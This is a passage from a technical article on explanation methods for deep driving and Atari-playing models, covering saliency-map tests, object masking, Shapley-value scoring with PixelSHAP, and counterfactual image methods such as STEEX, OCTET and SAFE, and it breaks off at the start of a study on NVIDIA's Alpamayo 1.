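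In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can hit the bricks from behind. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, and the area around the tunnel became fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

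Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. To Atrey and colleagues' surprise, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it should go next. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
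- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Every change to the displayed score made the agent play worse, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright on the saliency map as in the normal game. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in performance and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they did not show how the agent used it or that the agent was playing worse.

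The third claim was that the agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them, since enemies seemed to become brighter on the saliency maps as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the object-based maps showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance for the five enemies. The blurring-based maps showed a weak relation in the expected direction, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, the correlations for the blurring-based maps ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Watching the game could have given some support for the claim, but that support largely disappeared in the experiment.

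None of the three claims held up. The second failed less clearly than the others because the agent did depend on the score in some way, and a more modest claim would have held up. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it.

### From Atari to the road

Engineers make the same inference in driving. When a saliency map highlights a traffic light and the car stops, an engineer assumes that the model recognised red. In Atrey and colleagues' form, the claim is that the light is salient, so the model has learned to recognise red, resulting in stopping. An engineer can test this claim by turning the light green and checking whether the car still stops.

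The results apply less directly to driving models. Atrey and colleagues picked claims that were unusual, interesting or popular, so three failures out of three can't be used to estimate how often such claims fail in general. They trained one type of agent on two games that respond identically to the same moves every time, which makes a sequence of moves easier to memorise. Driving models that learn from varied recordings have less opportunity to memorise sequences, although they can memorise familiar streets.

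The expectation behind the Breakout test is also strict. An agent that had almost always dug its tunnels on one side might really aim at tunnels, but only on that side. It is reasonable for a driving model to treat left and right differently, because oncoming traffic comes from one side. Moving a pedestrian by half a metre is therefore a fairer test of such a model than moving her across the road.

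Researchers can run the same kind of experiment in a simulator such as CARLA, but with a recording of a real street they have to edit the footage. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes would not work well with agents that have a memory, since earlier changes could influence later decisions. The same problem applies to driving models that carry information over from previous frames. The habit they criticised persists, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes experimental checks of such interpretations as rare.

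### The case for pixels

Scores can be given to objects instead, but the model may not represent the scene in terms of the objects we name. Atrey and colleagues warn that an agent may divide its world very differently from the way the game's designers do. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features in a driving model that respond to cars ahead but differ in their sensitivity to the car's distance, type and colour, and the single label "car" would combine them all. PilotNet's maps highlighted the bases of cars, which suggests that the network used the place where a car meets the road, a detail that a coloured box around the whole car would have hidden.

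A pixel map can also mark things that nobody thought to list. An object detector has a fixed set of categories, which might include "building" but not "green reflection on a building". Shadows, dirt on the lens and a date stamp in the corner of the recordings are likely to be missing too. If a model steers by a shadow, an object-level explanation has to leave the shadow out or attribute its effect to something nearby. Atrey and colleagues could test the role of an unexpected cue, the displayed score in Amidar, because they had noticed it on a map.

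For some faults, the location is all an engineer needs. Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the output of a planner called iPad to its rear camera. Removing the camera's image also left the internal features they studied unchanged. Without identifying any concept or object, an engineer could decide whether to drop the camera or change the training so that the model uses it. Zablocki describes a deliberately flawed model in which obstacles on either side of the road influence the answer to "can turn right". In a scene with cars only on the left, a faithful map for that answer would mark those cars, and their location would be enough to expose the fault.

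Highlighting important regions can reveal that a driving model relies on the wrong part of the image, but not that it relies on the wrong property of the right part, as when a car stops at every traffic light, whatever its colour.

### Which questions each unit can answer

The table assumes that every score is faithful and that the engineer only reads the explanation, without running further tests.

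| Question | Pixels | Whole objects | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything beside the road affect the steering? | Yes | Only things on the list | Only things that someone has named |
| Which road user contributed most? | Yes, if they do not overlap | Yes | Only which type of road user |
| Did the light's colour matter? | No | No | Yes, if the model represents it separately |
| Did the car brake because the one ahead was getting closer? | No | No | Yes, if the model represents it separately |
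| Did the car accelerate because the lane was clear? | Only in comparison with a blocked lane | Only in comparison with a blocked lane | Yes, with a concept such as "blocked lane" |
| Did the car wait because another had right of way? | No | Only whether the objects acted together, if pairs have scores | Yes, if the model represents it separately |

Where the table has a "No", the engineer can often get an answer by changing the scene and running the model again. A pixel map helps her choose what to change, especially when she would not have thought of the cause herself.

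## Scoring whole objects by masking them

The simplest way to score an object is to hide it and see how much the driving model's output changes. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues at Nagoya University based an explanation method on this idea in *More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models* (2023).

1. Run the driving model on the original image *x* and record its output *f*(*x*).
2. Cover the bounding box of one object with grey pixels.
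3. Run the model on the altered image and record the new output.
4. Take the size of the difference as the object's score, and repeat for the next object.

In symbols, the score of object *i* is

*g*ᵢ = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with object *i* covered)|

A display then colours each box by its score. The method needs no access to the model's internals. It runs the model once on the original image and once for each object, so a dozen objects require 13 runs. XPeng's production model takes 70 milliseconds per run, so this would take at least 0.9 seconds.

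The absolute value bars in the formula drop the sign, so an object that made the car brake harder can get the same score as one that made it brake less. An engineer can avoid this by leaving the bars out. If the model has several outputs, she also needs a separate score for each to know which action the object affected.

### Ratings from eight drivers

To test their method, Zhang and colleagues built BDD-3AA, a dataset of 500 two-frame clips from city and residential streets. They labelled each clip with which of three actions were open to the driver, namely accelerating, steering left and steering right. A recording of what the driver did would show only one action, even where others were just as reasonable.

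They trained three networks to predict these labels. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 process each frame with a convolutional network and combine the results using a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. The third, 3D-CNN, applies its filters to both frames together. Each network trained on only 300 clips and doesn't output a steering angle or path, so all three are limited substitutes for a real driving model.

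Eight people with driving licences then compared the object scores with Grad-CAM maps of the same networks. They rated each picture from 1 (hard to trust) to 5 (easy to trust). In a second test, Zhang and colleagues divided the image into 64 cells and revealed the four most important ones, one after another. The participants judged from these cells which actions were available, and later judged again from the whole image. An explanation did well if the two judgements agreed. Object scores did better than Grad-CAM on both tests for all three networks.

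The second test put objects at a disadvantage in one respect. An object counted only towards the cell containing its centre, so the cell revealed for a nearby lorry might show little more than a patch of its side.

Both tests measure persuasibility. Suppose a network brakes for parked vans. A faithful explanation would mark the van, but that would not help anyone judge whether the car can accelerate, and participants would probably find the explanation hard to trust. An explanation that wrongly marked a red light would do better on both tests.

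### Comparing boxes and pixels at equal area

In the 2024 comparison, Zhang and colleagues therefore added a fidelity test. They kept the dataset and the three networks, and added plain gradients and integrated gradients as competing methods alongside Grad-CAM.

The fidelity test is a deletion test, adapted so that it can compare boxes with pixels. Hiding one car removes far more of the image than hiding one pixel, so the test compares the methods only when they hide the same area. If the boxes of the top three objects cover 23 per cent of the image, the rival method hides its top 23 per cent of pixels. For each masked area *a*, the test computes

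*g*(*a*) = average over images of F1(prediction with the top *a* hidden, original prediction)

The F1 score measures how closely the network's predictions after masking match its original ones, and is 1 if they are identical. Fidelity is the area under the curve of F1 score against the percentage of the image hidden. The curve runs from 1 to 60 per cent because covering every object never hid more than 60 per cent of the image. A smaller area is better because it means hiding the marked parts changed the predictions more.

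Five people with driving licences, at least three for each clip, repeated the two tests of persuasibility.

| Network | Method | Fidelity area (lower is better) | Agreement between partial and whole image | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | Object masking | 30.94 | 74.55% | 4.20 |
| | Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 73.68% | 3.25 |
| | Integrated gradients | 32.01 | 73.07% | 3.31 |
| | Plain gradient | 44.27 | 72.60% | 3.43 |
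| LRCN-50 | Object masking | 40.01 | 75.14% | 3.52 |
| | Grad-CAM | 47.30 | 71.89% | 2.91 |
| | Integrated gradients | 42.18 | 72.90% | 2.74 |
| | Plain gradient | 46.37 | 73.45% | 2.99 |
| 3D-CNN | Object masking | 33.41 | 75.74% | 3.82 |
| | Grad-CAM | 38.64 | 73.93% | 3.20 |
| | Integrated gradients | 38.97 | 72.45% | 3.17 |
| | Plain gradient | 39.37 | 73.00% | 3.24 |

Object masking came first on every measure for every network, but its margin varied widely. Dividing a fidelity area by 59, the width of the range, gives the average F1 score, where lower is better. On LRCN-18, object masking averaged 0.52 and integrated gradients 0.54, which is close to a tie. On 3D-CNN, object masking averaged 0.57 and the best rival 0.65.

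Participants rated the object explanations 0.53 to 0.77 points higher than the best pixel method. In the partial-image test, the object explanations led by only 0.87 to 1.81 percentage points. Participants liked the coloured boxes much better than heat maps, but the boxes were hardly better at picking out what people needed to judge the scene.

Among the three pixel methods, plain gradients got the highest rating on every network but had the worst fidelity on two of them. A developer who chose among the three by rating would therefore have picked the least faithful one on those two networks.

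### What the fidelity test rewards

Five participants are too few to support firm conclusions, and the study gives no margins of error for the tests with people. The participants could also tell which kind of explanation they were rating, because boxes and heat maps look different.

The fidelity result has a more basic weakness, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Object masking ranks objects by how much the prediction changes when a grey box covers them. The fidelity test then covers the top-ranked objects with grey and measures the change again. The method does well partly because its ranking is based on a measurement similar to the one used in the test. Yang and colleagues' planner maps had the same advantage over RISE.

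The shape of the masks may also affect the comparison. Integrated gradients often mark scattered pixels, and a network may still recognise a car covered in grey specks, whereas a grey box hides the car completely. Integrated gradients could therefore mark the right car and still do worse. The two curves are also based on different images when the masked area is large, because a pixel method can hide half of any image, while object masking can do so only if the objects are large or numerous enough.

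Object masking also favours large boxes. Both Nagoya studies report that a larger grey area tends to change the prediction more, and the 2023 study adds that this happens whatever the object is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people find the scores persuasive, since near objects look larger and usually matter more to a driver. But a van parked close to the camera also has a large box. An engineer could check whether its score comes from the van or from the grey area by placing a box of the same size over empty road and comparing the two scores.

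Grey boxes only partly explain why larger objects score higher. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) replaced objects with realistic background and still found a weak link between an object's size and the change in the planned path, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out box size as the explanation for the ratings. They trained simple models on lists of the objects in each clip, without images, and scored the objects with LIME. On average, participants found these scores slightly more persuasive than those from object masking, which suggests that people like object scores even when no box hides anything. The comparison is confounded, though, because the two sets of scores explain different models. The simple models were less accurate and may have used more obvious cues.

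### Causes that back each other up

Even with a perfect way of hiding objects, masking them one at a time gives odd results at the invented crossing. Hiding either the red light or the pedestrian lowers the brake score only from 0.9 to 0.8, so each scores 0.1, and the parked van scores 0.

The three scores add up to 0.2, although the objects together account for 0.9. Either the light or the pedestrian is enough to keep the car braking, so hiding only one of them doesn't make it drive on. Hiding both would, but the method never does this, so the scores miss their combined effect.

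Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the expression "1 OR 1" to illustrate the problem. The expression is true if at least one of its two values is 1. If you hide either value, the answer is still certain to be true, so the hidden value seems irrelevant. Testing one value at a time therefore suggests that the answer depends on neither.

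Their solution is to observe every combination of hidden and visible features and to divide the output using Shapley values. With *n* objects, the Shapley value of object *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over every group of objects that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of objects in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those objects are visible. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the objects in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the model's output when *i* is also visible. The calculation for the red light looks like this.

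| Already visible | Weight | Brake score without and with the light | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.267 |
| Van | 1/6 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.133 |
| Pedestrian | 1/6 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.017 |
| Pedestrian and van | 1/3 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.033 |

The contributions add up to 0.45. The same calculation gives the pedestrian 0.45 and the van 0, because the van never adds any braking. The scores now sum to 0.9, which is all of the braking.

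Shapley values meet two more conditions besides the two mentioned under kernel SHAP, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko list these too. Objects that have the same effect in every combination get the same score. If an engineer adds two outputs together, each object's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two outputs. *Explaining by Removing* identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, including LIME and SHAP. It shows that all of them are implicitly linked to cooperative game theory, and argues for the Shapley value over other ways of dividing the credit.

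Shapley values lose some information too. In the kernel SHAP example, they give each cue 0.45 both in the original model and in the one that brakes hard only when both cues are present. Masking one object at a time distinguishes the models, because each cue scores 0.1 in the original and 0.8 in the other.

Subtracting the Shapley value from the single-masking score shows how two causes interact, because the result is half of the interaction score described earlier. This difference is −0.35 for the original model, where either cue can replace the other, and +0.35 for the second model, which needs both.

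Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of objects. A dozen objects have 4,096 combinations, which would take XPeng's model nearly five minutes at 70 milliseconds each. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid most of these runs by sampling. They add the features in a random order, record how much each one changes the model's output, and average over many orders. The average approaches the true Shapley value as the number of samples grows.

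### PixelSHAP

PixelSHAP applies Shapley values to the objects in an image. Goldshmidt developed it at the company Nexar for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and presented it in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025). A second paper by Goldshmidt, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), tests it on driving scenes.

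To compare written answers numerically, PixelSHAP uses a text-embedding program to convert each one into a vector that represents its meaning. The value *v*(*S*) is the similarity between the vector for the original answer and the vector for the answer the model gives when only the objects in *S* are visible. An object scores highly if hiding it changes what the model writes.

This measure is crude for driving. "The car may proceed" and "the car may not proceed" can have similar vectors despite their opposite meanings. The written answer may also have little to do with the car's path, as the experiments on ORION showed. To explain a driving model directly, an engineer would replace *v*(*S*) with the brake score or a number taken from the planned path. The rest of the method would stay the same.

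Goldshmidt compares three ways of hiding an object. Painting over its exact outline leaves a silhouette, from which the model may still recognise a pedestrian. Painting over the whole bounding box removes the silhouette but may also cover part of a neighbouring car. The third way, bounding box with overlap avoidance, is meant to remove the silhouette without covering neighbouring objects.

1. Cover the object's whole bounding box.
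2. Find the other objects whose outlines reach into the box.
3. Restore the pixels of those objects.

This works well for objects that stand side by side. But if a pedestrian stands in front of the van, the van's visible pixels surround her outline. Restoring them leaves a grey pedestrian shape against the van, so the silhouette that the box was supposed to remove is still visible.

### How many combinations PixelSHAP tries

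Scenes with 10 to 15 objects have between 1,024 and 32,768 combinations, so PixelSHAP also tests only a sample of them. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* gives the sample size for such scenes as 100 to 300 model queries in one passage and as two to three times the number of objects, which would be 20 to 45, in another. Either way, one image takes about a minute or less, which is fine for reviewing recordings but too slow for use in a moving car.

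PixelSHAP first masks each object on its own and only then adds random combinations. With a small sample, most of the evidence therefore comes from masking single objects. This can understate the importance of two objects when either one is enough to produce the model's output, because masking one leaves the other visible.

Goldshmidt argues that single masking is already a good approximation, citing a 92 per cent correlation with exact Shapley values. That figure comes from TokenSHAP, an earlier method for scoring the words in a text prompt, and road scenes may contain more duplicate evidence than prompts do. Correlation also does not reveal the error at the crossing, where single masking scores the light, pedestrian and van 0.1, 0.1 and 0, while their Shapley values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0. The two lists correlate perfectly, although the single-masking scores account for less than a quarter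 of the braking.

In other scenes, the two methods also rank the objects differently. Suppose either the light or the pedestrian alone gives a brake score of 0.8, both together still give 0.8, and the van adds 0.05 in every combination. Masking one object at a time then gives 0 for the light, 0 for the pedestrian and 0.05 for the van, so the van ranks first. The Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05, so the van ranks last.

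### Results on driving images

For the driving test, three annotators worked with 250 images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. They picked an object at random in each image and wrote a question that required looking at it, such as which vehicle poses the greatest safety concern. The test kept only scenes where the annotators largely agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.7. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.)

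The table shows how often the highest-scoring object was the one the annotators had chosen. RISE-Objects is a version of RISE that hides random groups of whole objects.

| Vision-language model | PixelSHAP, neighbours restored | PixelSHAP, exact outline | PixelSHAP, plain box | RISE-Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 59.2% | 55.7% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.7% | 62.1% | 59.4% | 47.6% |
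| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 45.6% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 53.4% | 44.8% |

Always choosing the largest object would have matched the annotators' choice in 38.4 per cent of scenes, and always choosing the most central one would have matched it in 31.7 per cent. When neighbours were restored, PixelSHAP's top three objects included the annotators' choice in 71 to 86 per cent of scenes, compared with 62.5 per cent for the three largest objects.

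PixelSHAP clearly outperforms the simple rules. The choice between restoring neighbours and using the exact outline matters less, and makes almost no difference for the last two models. A percentage measured on 250 images has a margin of error of about six points, though comparisons on the same images are somewhat more precise. RISE-Objects scores the same units, so its lower results must come from how it samples, masks and averages, not from scoring objects.

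None of the four models in the table drives a car. The results show that PixelSHAP can often find the object a question is about, but not whether it can explain a planned path.

The two papers also give conflicting accounts of how their second dataset, drawn from the general photograph collection COCO, was made. According to the first paper, GPT-4o wrote the questions and chose the target objects, but the second attributes this work to human annotators. Yet the PixelSHAP figures on COCO match to two decimal places in both papers, for all four models and all three ways of masking. Two different sets of targets are unlikely to produce the same figures, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. This does not directly affect the driving images, but it is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the test.

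### Agreement with annotators

Matching the annotators' choice mainly measures persuasibility. The annotators marked the object a person would look at to answer the question, and nobody knows which object the model used. Suppose GPT-4o uses the colour of the traffic light to decide whether it is safe to proceed, but the annotators chose the pedestrian. A faithful explanation that marks the light would count as a failure.

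Agreement with the annotators would be decent evidence of fidelity if the test counted only correct answers and each question could be answered only by looking at one object. A model that answered such a question correctly would almost certainly have used that object. But the test also counts incorrect answers, and a model could answer a question about the greatest safety concern from the general layout of the scene.

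PixelSHAP's higher agreement with the human annotators for GPT-4o and Gemini is hard to interpret. Goldshmidt takes the similar pattern on COCO as a sign that more advanced models focus more precisely on the relevant objects, but PixelSHAP could just as well be more accurate for some models than for others. When it misses the annotators' object, the human label cannot show whether the model used something else or the explanation is wrong.

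The first paper also measures how far the model's answer moves from the original when the top-ranked object is hidden, which is closer to fidelity. On COCO, covering the plain box caused the largest change for all four models. For GPT-4o, the change was 30.3 with a plain box and 27.6 with neighbours restored, but the ranking agreed with the target object more often when neighbours were restored, in 61 per cent of images against 53 per cent. A developer would therefore choose a different mask depending on which measure they used.

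Neither result shows which mask is more faithful, because a plain box hides more of the image and so changes the answer more. Hiding the largest object produced a change of 23.7, more than PixelSHAP achieved with exact outlines on three of the four models, yet the largest object was the target in only 23 per cent of images. As in the Nagoya studies, a measure based on masking gives larger objects higher scores.

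### Objects missing from the list

The Nagoya studies took their objects from hand-drawn labels in the dataset. A car on the road has to rely on a detector, as PixelSHAP does. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* reports that PixelSHAP's performance fell by 8 to 15 per cent when the outlines of the objects were distorted by 10 to 30 per cent. Its performance also got worse in scenes with more than 15 objects, where many overlap.

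Missing an object distorts the scores more than outlining it inaccurately. Suppose the detector overlooks the pedestrian at the crossing, who is standing well away from the van. She gets no score and stays visible in every altered image. The light's Shapley value falls from 0.45 to 0.1, because the car now brakes for her whether the light is visible or not. Hardly anything on the list then appears to have caused the braking.

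An engineer can catch this by hiding every object on the list at once. The brake score is still 0.8, so either something outside the list or the grey boxes themselves must be making the car brake. She would have to run this test separately, because masking objects one at a time never hides them all together.

The check doesn't reveal the overlooked pedestrian if she is standing in front of the van. The van's box then covers her too, and PixelSHAP cannot restore an object that the detector never found. Hiding every listed object brings the brake score down to 0, as it would if the list were complete. The light and the van each get a Shapley value of 0.45, even though the van has no effect on the braking.

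## Removing or altering objects in realistic images

Covering a pedestrian with a grey box hides her but also adds an unrealistic object to the image. Counterfactual methods fill the space with a plausible background, such as road and shopfronts, so the driving model receives an ordinary picture of a street without a pedestrian. Some of these methods remove one object at a time and measure how much the decision changes. Others start from a different decision, such as "go" instead of "stop", and search for a slightly changed scene that would produce it, which is called the counterfactual explanation.

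Searching directly among pixels does not work well. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. An engineer who asked for the smallest pixel change that turns "stop" into "go" might get the same street with faint noise added, and would learn nothing about traffic lights or pedestrians. Most methods therefore use a generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic street images from a list of numbers. The search changes those numbers instead of the pixels, so the results look more or less like streets.

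### When "stop" becomes "go"

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, wanted to find the object that makes a human driver stop, and used a driving model as a stand-in for the driver. They trained the model to label clips of about one second as "Go" or "Stop", where "Stop" also covers yielding and steering around something.

1. Detect every vehicle and pedestrian and track them through the clip.
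2. Choose one object and mark its bounding box as missing in every frame.
3. Delete the object from the list of tracked objects that the model also receives.
4. Run the model again and record its score for "Go".
5. Repeat for every other object, and report the one whose removal gives the highest "Go" score.

Marking a box as missing works because the model contains partial convolutions, layers first developed to repair damaged pictures. They compute their output from the remaining pixels, so the network fills the gap internally. But engineers have to build these layers into the driving model, so the full method cannot explain a finished model that lacks them.

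Li and colleagues also trained the model on clips with objects removed. If the driver had kept going, they removed a random object and kept the label "Go", since removing an object is very unlikely to make a driver stop. They could not do the same for "Stop", because a driver may have more than one reason to stop. For example, if a car is waiting behind another at a red light, the light is still red after the car ahead is removed.

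The test used Honda recordings in which people had labelled the cause of each stop. The table shows how often the chosen box matched the labelled one, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the two must overlap. The middle column gives results for Kim and Canny's masking test, adapted to whole objects.

| Reason for stopping or swerving | Random object | Attention map and masking | Removal with partial convolutions |
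|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1% | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4% | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Congestion | 5.5% | 62.7% | 81.0% |

The method did much better than chance but usually missed the labelled pedestrian. A miss can mean that the removal test picked the wrong object, or that the model stopped for something other than what stopped the driver. In one failure, the driver was about to turn right and had stopped for a car, but the method picked a white pickup truck. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model misjudging where the driver was heading.

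The procedure always selects an object, even when no removal changes "Stop" to "Go". At the invented crossing, it would consider the pedestrian and the van but not the red light, because Li and colleagues include only vehicles and pedestrians. If the "Go" score is 1 minus the brake score, removing the pedestrian raises it from 0.1 to 0.2, while removing the van leaves it at 0.1. The procedure would therefore select the pedestrian, although the car would still stop for the light. The test excluded stops for red lights and signs, where this problem would matter most.

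Another problem appeared when several people were crossing together. Removing any one of them gave a high "Go" score, even though the car should still stop for the others. Li and colleagues suspected that the partial convolutions were also weakening the traces of neighbouring pedestrians. When they instead painted each person out of the image and ran the same model without marking anything as missing, the "Go" scores fell. The removal method can therefore change the explanation even when it does not use a grey box.

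*DROID* (2021) extends this work with a redesigned model of how drivers reach decisions. It still learns only from how drivers responded, without labels for the objects that caused the response.

### Changing appearance with STEEX

Removing a traffic light does not show whether its colour mattered. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) keeps every object in place and changes how objects look. It explains a network that decides from a street image whether the car can move forward or should stop or slow down.

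1. A segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class in the image with a list of numbers.
3. A generator rebuilds the image from the map of labels and these descriptions.
4. A search adjusts the descriptions until the driving model's decision flips, with a penalty for moving far from the original values.

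The user can restrict the search to chosen classes, such as traffic lights. If the decision then flips when a light turns from red to green, she learns that the decision depends on the light's color, which a heat map cannot show.

The method also cannot move a pedestrian off the road or add a car, because its map of labels is fixed. It therefore cannot show that a car's distance mattered. All cars in the image share one description, so the search may restyle every car when only one affects the decision.

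### Moving, restyling and removing objects with OCTET

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, replace the fixed map with movable ellipses called "blobs". Their generator, based on a network called BlobGAN, draws each street scene from up to 40 blobs. Five numbers set a blob's position, size, proportions and angle, and a longer list sets its style. The blobs are not labelled, but during training some come to represent particular things, such as a car straight ahead. If a blob's size drops to zero or below, the object it represents disappears.

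An encoder first estimates the blobs for a real photograph, and an optimisation step refines them until the generator reproduces the photograph closely. The search for a counterfactual then minimises

L(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y*) + *λ* · Σₖ (‖*φ*ₖ − *φ*ₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖*ψ*ₖ − *ψ*ₖ⁰‖₁)

Here *z* is the set of all blob values, *G*(*z*) is the image the generator draws from them, and *f* is the driving model. The first term, L, is large when the model's decision differs from the target decision *y*, such as "can turn left". The second term adds up how far each blob *k*'s spatial and style values are from their original values, *φ*ₖ⁰ and *ψ*ₖ⁰, and *λ* sets the weight of this distance.

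The double bars with a small 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. STEEX squares the differences instead, which gives a smaller penalty when a change is spread over many values. Changing one value by 4 then gives a penalty of 16, while changing four values by 1 each gives only 4. With absolute differences, both penalties are 4, so the search tends to leave most objects unchanged instead of altering many slightly.

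In one scene, the driving model predicted that the car could go left. OCTET moved the parked cars on the left closer, and the prediction flipped. When Zemni and colleagues let OCTET change only the road, it added a double line, which also flipped the prediction. A saliency map of the original scene could not have marked the closer cars or the double line, because neither was in that scene.

Zemni and colleagues could also test a single object. In another scene, the car ahead seemed to be braking, but the model did not output "stop". It would have done so if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. The model also output "stop" when a second car elsewhere in the scene had its brake lights on, which the researchers had not expected and thought worth investigating.

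An engineer can run the model on the original and altered images to confirm that its decisions differ. It is less certain which change flipped the decision, because the counterfactual may move a car, brighten its brake lights and repaint a road marking all at once. She can't tell just by looking at the two images, but she could undo the changes one at a time and run the model again.

The rebuilt photograph also differs from the original before the search starts. Zemni and colleagues report that the driving model's decision stayed the same after rebuilding in 91.3 per cent of images, and they identify rebuilding as the main reason some counterfactuals contain too many changes. Each explanation takes about 28 seconds when the computer processes 16 at a time, and rebuilding takes up 85 per cent of that time.

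### Could people find a planted fault?

Zemni and colleagues tested whether OCTET's images help people understand a model. They deliberately trained a network to have the fault mentioned earlier, so a car on either side of the road could affect its decision about whether a right turn was possible.

Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning took part online, split at random into two groups of 20. Both groups saw 16 street images with the network's decisions, and one group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each image. Both groups then guessed the network's decisions on 12 new images without explanations. Each set had equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions, so a participant who judged only whether a right turn was possible would have matched the network only half the time. Five versions of the form used different images to reduce the influence of any one selection.

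| Group | Correct guesses about the network | Mentioned "left" when describing its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| With OCTET | 70% | 65% |
| Without explanations | 52.5% | 0% |

The difference in correct guesses was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0028). Nobody in the control group noticed the fault. One participant who was given explanations plausibly suggested that the developers had mirrored training images without swapping the left and right labels.

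Counting the word "left" is a rough measure. One participant, for example, wrote that a car on the left made "can't turn" more likely, but named a different behaviour when asked about problems. Seven of the 20 participants did not mention the left side, although the form asked directly about unexpected behaviour and each had seen 16 counterfactuals.

The control group also had no explanations, so the test shows only that OCTET is better than having none. Saliency maps might also have exposed this fault, and a third group given them would have shown whether OCTET is better.

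### SAFE and the smallest change

In *SAFE*, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) object that STEEX and OCTET change only the features a user has selected. A counterfactual explanation should be the smallest change that flips the decision, but that change may involve features the user did not select. For example, if a user allows only the traffic lights to change, the search may have to turn a light fully green even though fading a distant car slightly would have been enough.

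SAFE uses a saliency map to choose where to edit. A Grad-CAM map marks the regions that matter for the current decision, and a generator then receives the image, the map and the target decision and produces a changed image. During training, the generator pays a penalty for changes outside the marked regions:

penalty = Σ |*x* − *x*′| · (1 − *s*)

The sum runs over all pixels, *x* is the original image, *x*′ the changed one, and *s* the saliency, from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel's brightness by 10 adds 1 to the sum where the saliency is 0.9 and 9 where it is 0.1. Other parts of the training encourage realistic images, the target decision and changes that the generator can reverse.

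SAFE flipped the decision in 93.8 per cent of images, compared with 55.1 and 56.4 per cent for two image-translation networks without saliency maps. In one scene, it erased the car ahead, and the decision changed from "stop" to "go". In another, the generator faded a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Together these changes produced "go", but the image does not show whether all three were necessary, and calling them minimal would be hard to justify.

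The objection applies only partly to the older methods, STEEX and OCTET, because choosing regions is optional in both. By default, STEEX searches the appearance of every class and OCTET searches every blob. Users narrow the search only to test a particular idea. The objection does apply to these narrowed searches and to STEEX's fixed layout, which prevents anything from being moved even in the default setting.

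SAFE steers its edits towards the regions Grad-CAM marks, so if the map misses a cause, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change it. For example, an empty patch of road may have low saliency even if a car placed there would flip the decision. The training does not guarantee that following the map leads to a global minimum, although Samadi and colleagues write that it does. Which change is smallest also depends on how change is measured. Moving a car by a metre changes many pixels but only one or two blob values, and if only pixels counted, the smallest change would often be adversarial noise.

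The experiments don't settle the dispute either. Samadi and colleagues report more realistic images than STEEX and OCTET, but somewhat fewer successful flips (93.8 per cent, against 97.3 for STEEX and 96.1 for OCTET). They took the other methods' figures from the earlier papers, which used larger images and a different driving network. Making SAFE's saliency penalty five times stronger raised the average pixel change from 0.021 to 0.026, when it should have kept the images closer to the originals.

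The more recent *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* edits objects or parts separately with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. Its tests use artificial scenes and portraits, so they do not show how well the method works on traffic images.

### Removing 3,062 objects from Alpamayo 1's view

The methods above explain choices between a few actions, but in July 2026 Panda and colleagues applied object removal to the path planned by NVIDIA's vision-language-action model Alpamayo 1. They took 210 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, and picked the most crowded front-camera image from each.

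1. A detector finds the objects, between 6 and 32 per image, and a second program traces their outlines.
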